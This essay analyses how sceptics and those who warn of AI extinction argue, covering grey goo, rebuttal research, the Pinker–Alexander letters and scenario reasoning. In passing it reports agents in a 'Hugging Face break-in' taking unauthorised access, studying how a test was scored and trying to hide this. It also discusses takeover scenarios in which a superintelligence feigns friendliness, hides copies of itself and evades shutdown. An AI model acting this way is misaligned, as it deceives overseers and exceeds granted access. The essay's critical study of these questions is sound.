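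Criti-hype is a useful idea when preparing a reply, but calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is wrong. The label fits only if the seller's claim is exaggerated. If a company truthfully says that its new pesticide kills everything, a neighbour who repeats this in alarm isn't spreading hype. To apply the label to AI, Marcus has to show that the systems are much weaker than people think, and he tries to. Critics of present harms can also engage in criti-hype, as when someone says that AI propaganda already decides elections and so helps the makers of propaganda software advertise it.

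Marcus mainly objects to the claim that powerful AI is *imminent*, which AI companies themselves like to make. A sceptic can dispute that claim with evidence without promoting the companies. Replying that superintelligence is coming but will be friendly does promote them, because it repeats their claim and leaves out the danger, the only part that might deter customers.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology went through a similar argument twenty years earlier. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He worried that robots, genetically engineered organisms and Drexler's self-replicating machines could multiply, so a single accident or malicious act might spread without limit. He proposed giving up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. Drexler's scenario was already called "grey goo", and by 2003 British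 newspapers were reporting that it worried Prince Charles, who later said he had never used the expression.

The most prominent rebuttal came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He argued that a machine could not place atoms one by one, because its fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. In December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their letters as its cover story, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening "our children". The exchange gave Drexler a famous opponent and many readers, but it also made him specify what he was and wasn't proposing.

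The British government had meanwhile asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), covered grey goo briefly. They had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to build them. They wrote far more about manufactured nanoparticles, which were already in some sunscreens and might behave differently in the body from larger particles of the same substance. They wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and asked for a research centre to study their effects.

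Drexler changed his position the same summer. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody would need a free-living replicator to make things cheaply. A desktop factory supplied from outside could do it, and would be no more able to escape than a printer. They still thought someone might build a replicator deliberately, but considered new weapons a more pressing danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

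In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized a habit among people who write about the ethics of new technology of treating a mere possibility as if it were coming. An ethicist might begin, "If nanotechnology ever lets us read one another's thoughts, then we will need new rules on privacy." By the next page the ethicist is discussing which rules to adopt, as though the mind-reading device were on its way and anyone who objected were unprepared. Nordmann concluded that imagined futures displace the present, and that ethical concern is too scarce to waste on them.

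Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculation could leave people unprepared for new problems. She argued, as Price later did, that high stakes can make an unlikely possibility worth attention. People also can't easily tell which futures are not credible without thinking about them first.

Nordmann's first point still holds despite this reply. A speaker who starts with "if" should keep the uncertainty to the end, and readers can check whether she does. His second point, about scarcity, restates the distraction hypothesis, and he gave no measurements. The history of nanotechnology offers some weak evidence against it. The 2003 act of Congress that set up a national nanotechnology programme also required research into ethical and environmental concerns and a study that would cover self-replicating machines. In Britain, ministers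 declined to fund the research centre on nanoparticles, and in 2007 their own scientific advisers criticised them for spending too little on the subject. Grey goo had almost vanished from policy by then, yet work on present harms was still short of money.

Grey goo had not caught the public's attention either. In a survey commissioned by the Royal Society in early 2004, only 29% of British adults said they had heard of nanotechnology.

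### Answering a denier

Staying silent can also do harm. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch measured that harm in six experiments with 1,773 people, reported in *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019). Participants followed a discussion in which someone denied established science on vaccination or climate change. In some versions nobody answered the denier. In others a defender of science corrected the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, or did both. One such technique is to demand that vaccines be 100% safe, which no medicine can be.

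Schmid and Betsch found that a denier did the most harm when nobody answered. Correcting the facts or exposing the denier's technique reduced the damage to people's attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated, but doing both worked no better than doing one. They found no sign that replies backfired, even among groups where they might have expected it, such as American conservatives. Replying didn't undo all of the harm, though, so they advised scientists to refuse a debate if refusing would get it cancelled.

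This is the best experimental evidence on the value of answering, but it applies only partly to a speculative catastrophe. Researchers know that vaccines work, so Schmid and Betsch could treat any shift towards the denier's view as a shift away from the truth. No one can judge a debate about extinction by AI that way, because a sceptic who makes an audience less worried may have corrected a mistake or caused one. Either side could also claim to be the scientist in the experiment and call its opponent the denier.

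The experiments also began after the denier had found an audience, and they didn't test whether answering a claim makes it look respectable. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, came closer to testing this in a 2016 study of false balance. He told people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions, then showed some of them a comment from one economist on each side. Those who saw the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which the economists nearly all agreed from questions that divided them, even though they could see the vote counts.

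A televised debate about extinction could distort opinion in the same way, in either direction, because giving each side one speaker suggests that researchers are evenly split. That would lend too much credibility to a claim that only a handful of researchers accept. But by 2026 the fear of AI catastrophe was no longer a fringe view among researchers, so pairing a worried scientist with one who calls the risk exactly zero might instead give the second more credibility than the surveys justify.

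### When to answer, ignore or redirect

The strongest reason to ignore a claim is that few people have heard it. Suppose a newspaper has a million readers, half of those who have heard a false claim believe it, and a rebuttal would change the minds of 30% of the believers. Suppose also that 1% of those who first learn of the claim from the rebuttal would believe it. If only 2% of readers had already heard the claim, the rebuttal would change 3,000 believers' minds but create 9,800 new believers. If 60% had heard it, the rebuttal would change 90,000 minds and create 4,000 new believers. With these invented numbers, a reply does more good than harm once about 6% of readers know the claim.

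Coxon's post spread so fast that no scientist could have kept it obscure by staying silent. An anonymous post with forty readers predicting that a particular chatbot will end the world on Friday is probably best left unanswered. Who the readers are also matters. If one of the forty is a minister's adviser drafting a bill, a private letter to the adviser would do more good than a newspaper column.

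A public response is worthwhile when the claim has an audience, someone is about to make a decision based on it, and the critic can address a particular step in the argument. Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection addressed such a step, though Drexler had a rejoinder. Dismissing a claim as science fiction leaves every step unanswered. Critics should also avoid exaggerating the technology while criticising it and, in a two-person debate, should say how many experts hold each view. A scientist should decline to appear if their presence is the only reason a producer will broadcast a baseless claim.

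The same conditions apply to people who warn about a risk. A safety researcher gains little by publicly answering an obscure blogger who says that AI is harmless, but has good reason to answer when a senator repeats the blogger's argument in a hearing.

Redirecting makes sense when the audience has to act on a nearer problem and would act the same way whoever is right about extinction. The Royal Society and the engineers did this with grey goo, after answering the question. A committee writing rules for AI agents in hospitals can hear in two minutes what a witness thinks about superintelligence, then spend the afternoon on who must report it when an agent alters a patient's records. If the bill would license the training of more powerful models, the committee needs to spend that time on the extinction claim itself.

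## How sceptics reply and how well each reply works

Sceptics can answer a warning of extinction by questioning the person who gives it or the argument behind it. Suppose a mechanic says your brakes are about to fail. If you have only his word, you should ask whether he earns commission on repairs and how often he has been wrong. If he takes off the wheel and shows you a brake pad worn down to the metal, neither question matters much, because you can see the wear yourself.

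Hubinger published no calculation with his 10% estimate, so his motives and record are evidence about how far to trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, argue that training gives machines drives nobody chose. Anyone can examine the premises of that argument, and its strength doesn't depend on who made it.

### Who gains from the warning

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to control. For instance, a large company might want rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Other critics say that companies talk about doom to avoid regulation. These motives should lead to opposite kinds of lobbying, so a company's record can help to tell them apart. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 a month before Sacks's accusation.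 The law's main duties fall on large developers, so it is poorly suited to shutting out small ones. But it also required little change from Anthropic, which already published safety plans.

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make the warning false. If a company would talk about extinction whether or not it believed in the danger, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should neither raise nor lower her estimate of the danger. She should also look for people who give the same warning without that motive. Prospect notes that Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Coxon also gave up a job, though a dramatic resignation can make a junior researcher famous, and that could be a motive too.

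The same test of financial interest applies to sceptics. Sankar's company sells AI software, and the Mechanize founders need AI to keep advancing. If a financial interest disqualified a speaker, the debate would lose many of its best-informed people on both sides.

The software engineer Ian Duncan objects on grounds of character rather than money. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) writes that the rationalist community around Yudkowsky gave rise to abusive experiments and race science, and that this history matters now that its alumni want the public to trust them on AI. People who ask for trust do invite such questions, but the answers are evidence only about those people, not about how training shapes a model. In *AI #189*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in October that personal attacks on people associated with AI safety, especially effective altruists, had become the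 main strategy for stopping the warnings from spreading. He belongs to the side under attack, but there were many examples of such attacks.

### Religion and science fiction

On Fox News on 16 September, Sankar called effective altruism a "doomsday cult" that had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing". Townhall (2026), a conservative website, reported this with approval and called AI doomerism Silicon Valley's science-fiction fantasy.

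AI was already a field of research in 1956, but Sankar presumably meant that the fear is older than today's systems. He is right, so today's systems can't have been the original reason for the fear, but that doesn't make it mistaken. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the Earth, decades before anyone could measure the warming. To show that the people he criticises are a cult in any sense that matters here, Sankar would need to show that they hold on to the belief whatever the evidence.

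Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method with theology. Besides arguing that nobody can test the theory, they give four reasons for the comparison: the theory concerns ideal, immensely powerful beings that don't exist, rests on long chains of abstract reasoning, explains its concepts through parables instead of defining them, and ends in a last judgment with no outcome between success and extinction. They don't just mean that the method sounds religious or is wrong. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because flat-Earthers start from something they have observed, however badly they interpret it. They also warn outsiders that it would be unfair to dismiss the two men simply by calling them religious leaders.

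This version is much better than Sankar's because a reader can check each of those reasons against the book. Many sceptics also complain about long chains of assumptions. In 2023 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accused the AI-risk community of adding "one dubious assumption after another", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. But a long chain is weak only if the assumptions in it are weak, so a critic still has to say which one fails.

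Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, compares extinction by AI to fiction. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, transcribed in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called it "a made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films, and put it "right up there" with aliens landing tomorrow. Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are certainly old. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", the robots wipe out humanity.

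But fiction writers sometimes describe a danger before it exists, as H. G. Wells did with atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Kaplan's point does weaken the evidence from public opinion. If a lifetime of such films would make people fear intelligent machines anyway, a poll that finds them afraid is very little evidence about the machines. His point is much less useful against researchers who give technical reasons. Mounk also mentioned a possible problem for this reply, which is that AI models are trained on the same stories and may learn from them how a machine is supposed to behave.

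### Failed prophecies

Another common reply is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The obvious answer is that if any of those predictions had come true, nobody would be left to make this observation. A better answer is that the predictions have little in common except their conclusion. For example, people who feared a comet in 1910 were wrong about comets, and we can learn almost nothing about the dangers of software from their mistake.

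A particular forecaster's record is much better evidence. Suppose she gave ten unrelated catastrophes a 20% chance each, and none happened by its stated date. Her forecasts implied a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11%, that none would happen. A rival who gave each a 1% chance implied 90%, so the record favours the rival by more than 8 to 1. This comparison works only if the same person or method produced all the forecasts and the dates have passed.

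Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, applies the argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, with the blogger Scott Alexander as a co-author. In one of its endings, a superintelligence pretends to be friendly, cures most diseases, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Writing on 23 November, Pinker points out that 2027 is about six weeks away and that the authors called it their most likely year when they published the scenario. He acknowledges that their medians were somewhat later.

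But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. If 2027 passes uneventfully, that will be evidence against the timetable, and so some evidence against extinction by 2030, but almost none against extinction in 2045. Naming a "most likely year" is also not always a bold prediction. A forecaster might give 2027 a 12% chance, 2028 11%, 2029 10%, and gradually less to each later year. 2027 is then her most likely year, even though she thinks there is an 88% chance that the event will happen in another year or never.

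### Present harms and human frailty

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a few executives and technologists dominate the discussion while others go unheard. Later that summer the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, listing wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat from AI.

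These harms are real, and victims can be found and interviewed. But listing them doesn't show that the speculative danger is unreal, or that a government has to choose between the two. The *Nature* editorial also relied on a speculative catastrophe when it warned that the race could lead to AI-powered weapons and a disastrous war. And sceptics who redirect attention to present harms may want opposite policies. *Nature* called for serious action on present risks, while Townhall lists fraud, deepfakes and biased outputs but adds that existing laws already cover many of them. An undecided listener can reasonably ask such a sceptic which law they want passed.

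A more ambitious version is that dealing with ordinary failings would also deal with the risk of extinction, so there is little need to study takeover by a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They collected its parts from interviews and press comments and set it out in steps. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with some human weakness, such as ignorance, greed or recklessness. We can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those weaknesses, which we already have other good reasons to do. So we needn't spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

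They accept that careful designers, users and regulators would prevent many serious harms, but they mainly doubt the last step. A government may need to study how a takeover could happen in order to know which weaknesses matter. For example, leaving a test computer connected to the internet is a small mistake if it runs a spreadsheet, but perhaps a very large one if it runs a swarm of AI agents.

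They also doubt that every route to disaster needs a human weakness. Separate teams might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. A defender can call that a collective weakness, but if every possible disaster counts as human weakness by definition, "reduce human weakness" is no longer advice about anything in particular. Finally, people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough. Leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply about AI that at least one side must be badly wrong, which hardly encourages confidence in human judgment. (It doesn't tell us which side, of course.)

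The argument would be sound for a particular measure that clearly helps on both counts, such as better isolation of test computers. Nobody has to settle the question of superintelligence before paying for that.

### Would people stop it in time?

Sceptics who make the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument accept that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but say that people would have many chances to prevent it. Pinker's short version, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), was that the way to deal with an imaginary Doomsday Computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in a 2023 essay that a superintelligence would need people for electricity and chips, much as we need plants for oxygen, so it would want to preserve us. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company,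 asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish chances to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence from chances afterwards. They think the later chances are poor, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate voters, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

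Much of that answer follows from the definition. If a machine is better than people at everything, including defeating people's plans, then no plan of ours will stop it. But it doesn't follow from the definition that the world will go straight from machines that are easy to control to one that nobody can control, and Barnett and colleagues dispute this step. They compare future AI systems with Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where it can resist control in some circumstances but people can still notice and correct faults.

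Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you try to enslave young dragons, it doesn't matter how slowly they grow, because once they are mature they will nod to one another and roast you. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth matters. Yudkowsky and Soares still have a fair logical point that nobody can learn from early failures if the dangerous fault appears only at full strength. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, as Barnett and colleagues would hope, but they also tried to cover it up, the kind of behaviour that makes Yudkowsky and Soares distrust early tests.

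Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have often shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and when an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause for six months, none did. Cooperation looks a little less hopeless now, although slowing down is harder than agreeing to do so. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

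Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend not building one. A sceptic who finds the checkpoint reassuring should therefore be able to name what observation would stop a project and who has the power to stop it. Otherwise, the sceptic has shown only that people could prevent the disaster, which most of those who warn about it already believe.

### Who counts as an expert

In October 2026 Prospect asked why journalists had treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities. It quoted Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says industry insiders get credulous interviews, while critics go unheard or end up in the "sceptics box". Prospect adds that AI researchers have long held a view of the mind that people who study minds find strange.

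The complaint is partly right, because the extinction claim involves several subjects and skill in pretraining language models qualifies nobody to judge all of them. A virologist knows more about whether a machine could make a lethal virus, and a historian of technology may know more about how fast factories would automate. But the critics' expertise is limited too. A linguist has no special knowledge of what next year's models will do, and people inside the companies have seen systems that she hasn't. Prospect itself says that AI's real successes in recent years have come from models that do one thing very well, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. That claim was hard to defend in a month when, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

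How much weight an expert's opinion deserves therefore depends on which step of the argument it addresses. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, but he has no special expertise on whether the world's armies would lose to one.

### Another account of the future

Some sceptics describe what they expect to happen instead. The best-known example is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect clever models to appear much faster than hospitals, banks and armies can safely adopt them, and they expect people to use the delay to work out how to control them. They also separate intelligence from power, and argue that a machine that passes every exam doesn't control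 anything until someone gives it control.

This reply makes predictions that people can check. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will spread slowly through dangerous work even while test scores rise quickly, and organisations that lose control of it will lose customers. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for their account, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. They could answer that ordinary computer security needs improving. If such improvements keep working as agents become more capable, their account will deserve more confidence.

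Another alternative is that alignment may be solved. In *against doom and pause ai*, the blogger segyges quotes an essay that calls the problem "fairly straightforward" for current agents built on language models, with a good chance of a solution within ten years. But according to the same essay, systems that keep learning or improve themselves will need constant adjustment, and those are the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

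### Accepting the danger and rejecting the cure

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is imaginary but that pursuing it can do harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the "eccentric way" in which a few companies develop AI and would change that rather than halt progress. Some people who think extinction quite likely still oppose a proposed remedy. Alexander, for example, supports a negotiated worldwide pause but argues against what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), in which worried employees resign and worried companies and countries stop even if their rivals carry on.

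Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, though he disagrees with it. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, survival will depend on careful people inside the companies that build the machines, and SURA removes them. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that public resignations have obviously worked.

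Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the chance of a worldwide pause is 10%, and the risk of extinction is 5% with a pause and 30% without one. The total risk is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30%, or 27.5%. Now suppose that resignations by careful researchers raise the risk without a pause from 30% to 35%. If they also raise the chance of a pause to 15%, the total risk rises to 30.5%. They would have to raise the chance of a pause to 25% just to keep the total risk at 27.5%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about Coxon's resignation, because they disagree about how much resignations raise the chance of a pause.

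A critic can accept that there is some risk but reject the proposed remedy. This reply is sound when the critic explains how the remedy would fail and which alternative would do better. If the critic rejects every proposed measure, accepting "some risk" makes little practical difference.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined the debate but set out his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

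Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know more about the world than it has learned by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever philosophers make of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He cites research in which a single common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions and a snake is long but not tall. Words such as "big" and "clever" are vague in close cases, but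 we can still use them in extreme ones, as when we say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander then says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much better. The 2022 discussion included a puzzle that the models of the day could not solve, about how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could solve it. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable the models would become.

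Most of Alexander's reply works. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, then it makes sense to call some models more intelligent than others, and Pinker's failed predictions are a good reason not to rely on his sense of where progress will stop. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability. His answer to Pinker's point about observation is weaker, because a machine that reasons brilliantly may still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow in a dish. The common factor also summarises existing tests, none of which measures whether a machine could overpower people trying to stop it.

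Pinker also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In his 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, which would lead a machine to resist being switched off even if it had no desire to dominate.

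That answers Pinker's objection about the alpha male, but he has another. In the most famous scenario, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He calls this preposterous partly because it assumes a system that pursues one goal and nothing else. A taxi driver needs petrol to reach the airport, but she doesn't seize a refinery, because she cares about other things too. Instrumental convergence is frightening mainly in machines much more single-minded than she is. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such machines, but it isn't encouraging that agents broke into another company to study how a test was scored.

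The Hinternet essay *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that we can't predict what an AI will do without knowing whether it really wants anything. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and answered that this depends on how you define the word. They are right about chess, since the program will defend its king either way. In unfamiliar situations, predicting what a machine will do would depend on whether it keeps pursuing the same aim, but it could do that without being conscious.

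Pinker and Alexander are closer on practical matters than their tone suggests. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, liability and human control. He thinks dramatising doomsday does nothing to help. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down. Hollis Robbins (2026), writing in the voice of Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, says both men consider AI dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban. That is nearly right, but a worldwide pause of the kind Alexander supports would be a ban while it lasted.

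They also disagreed about how to argue. Pinker called stage debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever insults and let the result depend on who bought tickets. He suggested that bets should be on verifiable predictions, not on who persuades a crowd. He apologised for any unintended offence but stood by the word "preposterous", saying it described ideas and not people.

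Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable. He complained that Pinker had said, or repeated from others, that those who fear AI do so because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

Pinker's rule about ideas and persons is good, and if Alexander's description is accurate, sharing such posts breaks it. Readers can check the description by looking at the posts. A person who passes on an insult to a large audience is partly responsible for it, even if someone else wrote it. Alexander's wish to watch Pinker "squirm" on stage also has little to do with finding the truth, as he admits. The letters served readers better than a debate would have, because each man had room to quote the other and readers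 had time to check.

### Gorillas, answered twice

In a 2015 radio interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's future to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what people do. In short, the claim is that once machines are smarter than us, our fate will depend on what they do.

One sceptic answers with Kaplan's line that aliens might land tomorrow too. The audience laughs, and an undecided listener learns that he considers a machine takeover absurd. But he hasn't explained why it is as improbable as an alien landing, so she can't check his reasoning and has no new reason to trust him.

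Another sceptic asks which of the gorilla's disadvantages we would share. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* asks this too, and objects that the comparison depicts helplessness without explaining how a machine's abilities would become power over people who oppose it. The sceptic might continue, "Gorillas never designed us, never tested us and couldn't cut off our food. People make the chips that AI runs on, supply the electricity and can delete a model. How would it get round that?"

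This answer may be wrong, but the listener can check it. She can find out whether AI agents have ever obtained computing power that nobody gave them, how many human workers a chip factory needs, and whether a company can find and shut down every copy of a model that has escaped. Suppose she reads that a group of agents has been renting servers with stolen money for months. That would refute one part of the sceptic's answer, but not the claim that chip factories need people.

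## How to warn about a risk that cannot be tested

Suppose an engineer thinks the old dam above a village may fail. She can argue to the villagers that it may fail because water is seeping under the wall and carrying soil away. She can give them a probability, such as a 20% chance of collapse by spring. She can describe what would happen if the wall gave way at night, or tell them that forty other engineers agree with her. Or she can talk about the cellars the seepage has already flooded, and hope that people who want dry cellars will vote to repair the dam.

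The villagers can check only the argument for themselves, by walking up the hill to look at the water. From the number they can learn how worried she is, but not why. The forty signatures help people who can't judge seepage, provided the signers have looked at the dam. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because it gave no reasons, people with different reasons could all sign it, but doubters could examine only the names.

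### Why stories persuade

People find an event more likely once they have pictured it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Labelling a story as fiction may not prevent this. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. Readers who became absorbed in it moved towards the beliefs it suggested, such as the belief that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. It made little difference whether the researchers had called the story fact or fiction. Stories don't always persuade, though. Field's reading experiment included a vivid scenario, and he couldn't show that it changed anybody's mind.

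Adding detail to a prediction can make it seem more likely while making it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this mistake in 1983, after asking 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events can't be more likely than the break alone, because every year with both is also a year with a break in relations. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

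A long scenario repeats this mistake many times. If each of ten stages has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker criticised, China steals an American company's best model in February 2027, the theft speeds up a race, and each month brings further developments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar story about Sable, an AI that escapes from an invented company called Galvanic. A reader who finds either story more convincing because of its details is mistaken, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

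### Why multiplying can mislead too

An ending can be likely even if any particular story that leads to it is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that events won't follow their story about Sable and that they are predicting only its ending. If many other paths lead to that ending, they could be right about it even though the story is almost certainly wrong.

Suppose there are five routes to disaster, each with five stages, and each stage has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Any one route then has a 33% chance of leading to disaster. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 86%. But routes usually overlap. If all five begin with the same two stages, such as somebody building a superintelligence and then losing control of it, the total can't exceed 64%, and here it is about 62%. A sceptic who wants to lower the total should therefore dispute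 a stage that every route needs.

Multiplying also goes wrong when people treat each stage as independent of the earlier ones. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and his point is correct, though he has an obvious interest in it.

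Writers can help by listing the premises their claim depends on separately from the details they added to make the story readable. The argument in *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over most AI research and on training producing aims that the developers didn't intend. It doesn't depend on the theft, the month or the names of the companies. Readers who see that list won't count a wrong month against the whole argument, or a correct one in its favour. The list would also partly answer the Mechanize founders' complaint about parables, because readers could check the premises as they would those of any other argument.

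Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description than when asked what percentage did. A writer can similarly ask readers to picture 100 possible futures, then say how many include a stolen model, how many include AI escaping control, and how many include both.

### What stories are good for

A story can help people notice harms they would otherwise miss. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 45 people to list the possible benefits and harms of a health product that uses AI. One group started straight away, another first read short stories in which such a product helped or hurt someone, and a third read the stories and also discussed them with AI characters playing experts.

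In the group without stories, three of the 17 types of harm made up 79% of the answers: damage to well-being, loss of a service, and invasion of privacy. Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are distributed more evenly. It was 2.33 for the group without stories, 2.93 for the readers and 3.70 for those who also had the discussion. Raising 2 to the power of each figure shows that the answers were as varied as if people had divided them equally among about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm.

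The range of benefits widened similarly, which suggests the stories got people thinking rather than just frightening them. But the sample was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Some participants may also have been remembering harms instead of imagining them. One mentioned "masking of feelings" as a harm, and the paper's example of a simulated consultation includes software that flags a patient for possibly masking emotion.

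Stories can add harms to a list without necessarily making it more accurate, so they are most useful early on, when a hospital or a government wants to know what to investigate. A committee deciding how much to spend on each danger needs other evidence.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners want to know which warnings make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

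Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Yet the same paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in its own survey were concerned about jobs. Many people may fear losing control of AI without seeing what a petition could do about it.

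The method only compares messages with each other, so the ranking could look the same whether all 18 would move people to act or none would. Nobody in the study had to sign or attend anything. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly written message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the mental health theme's result. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation.

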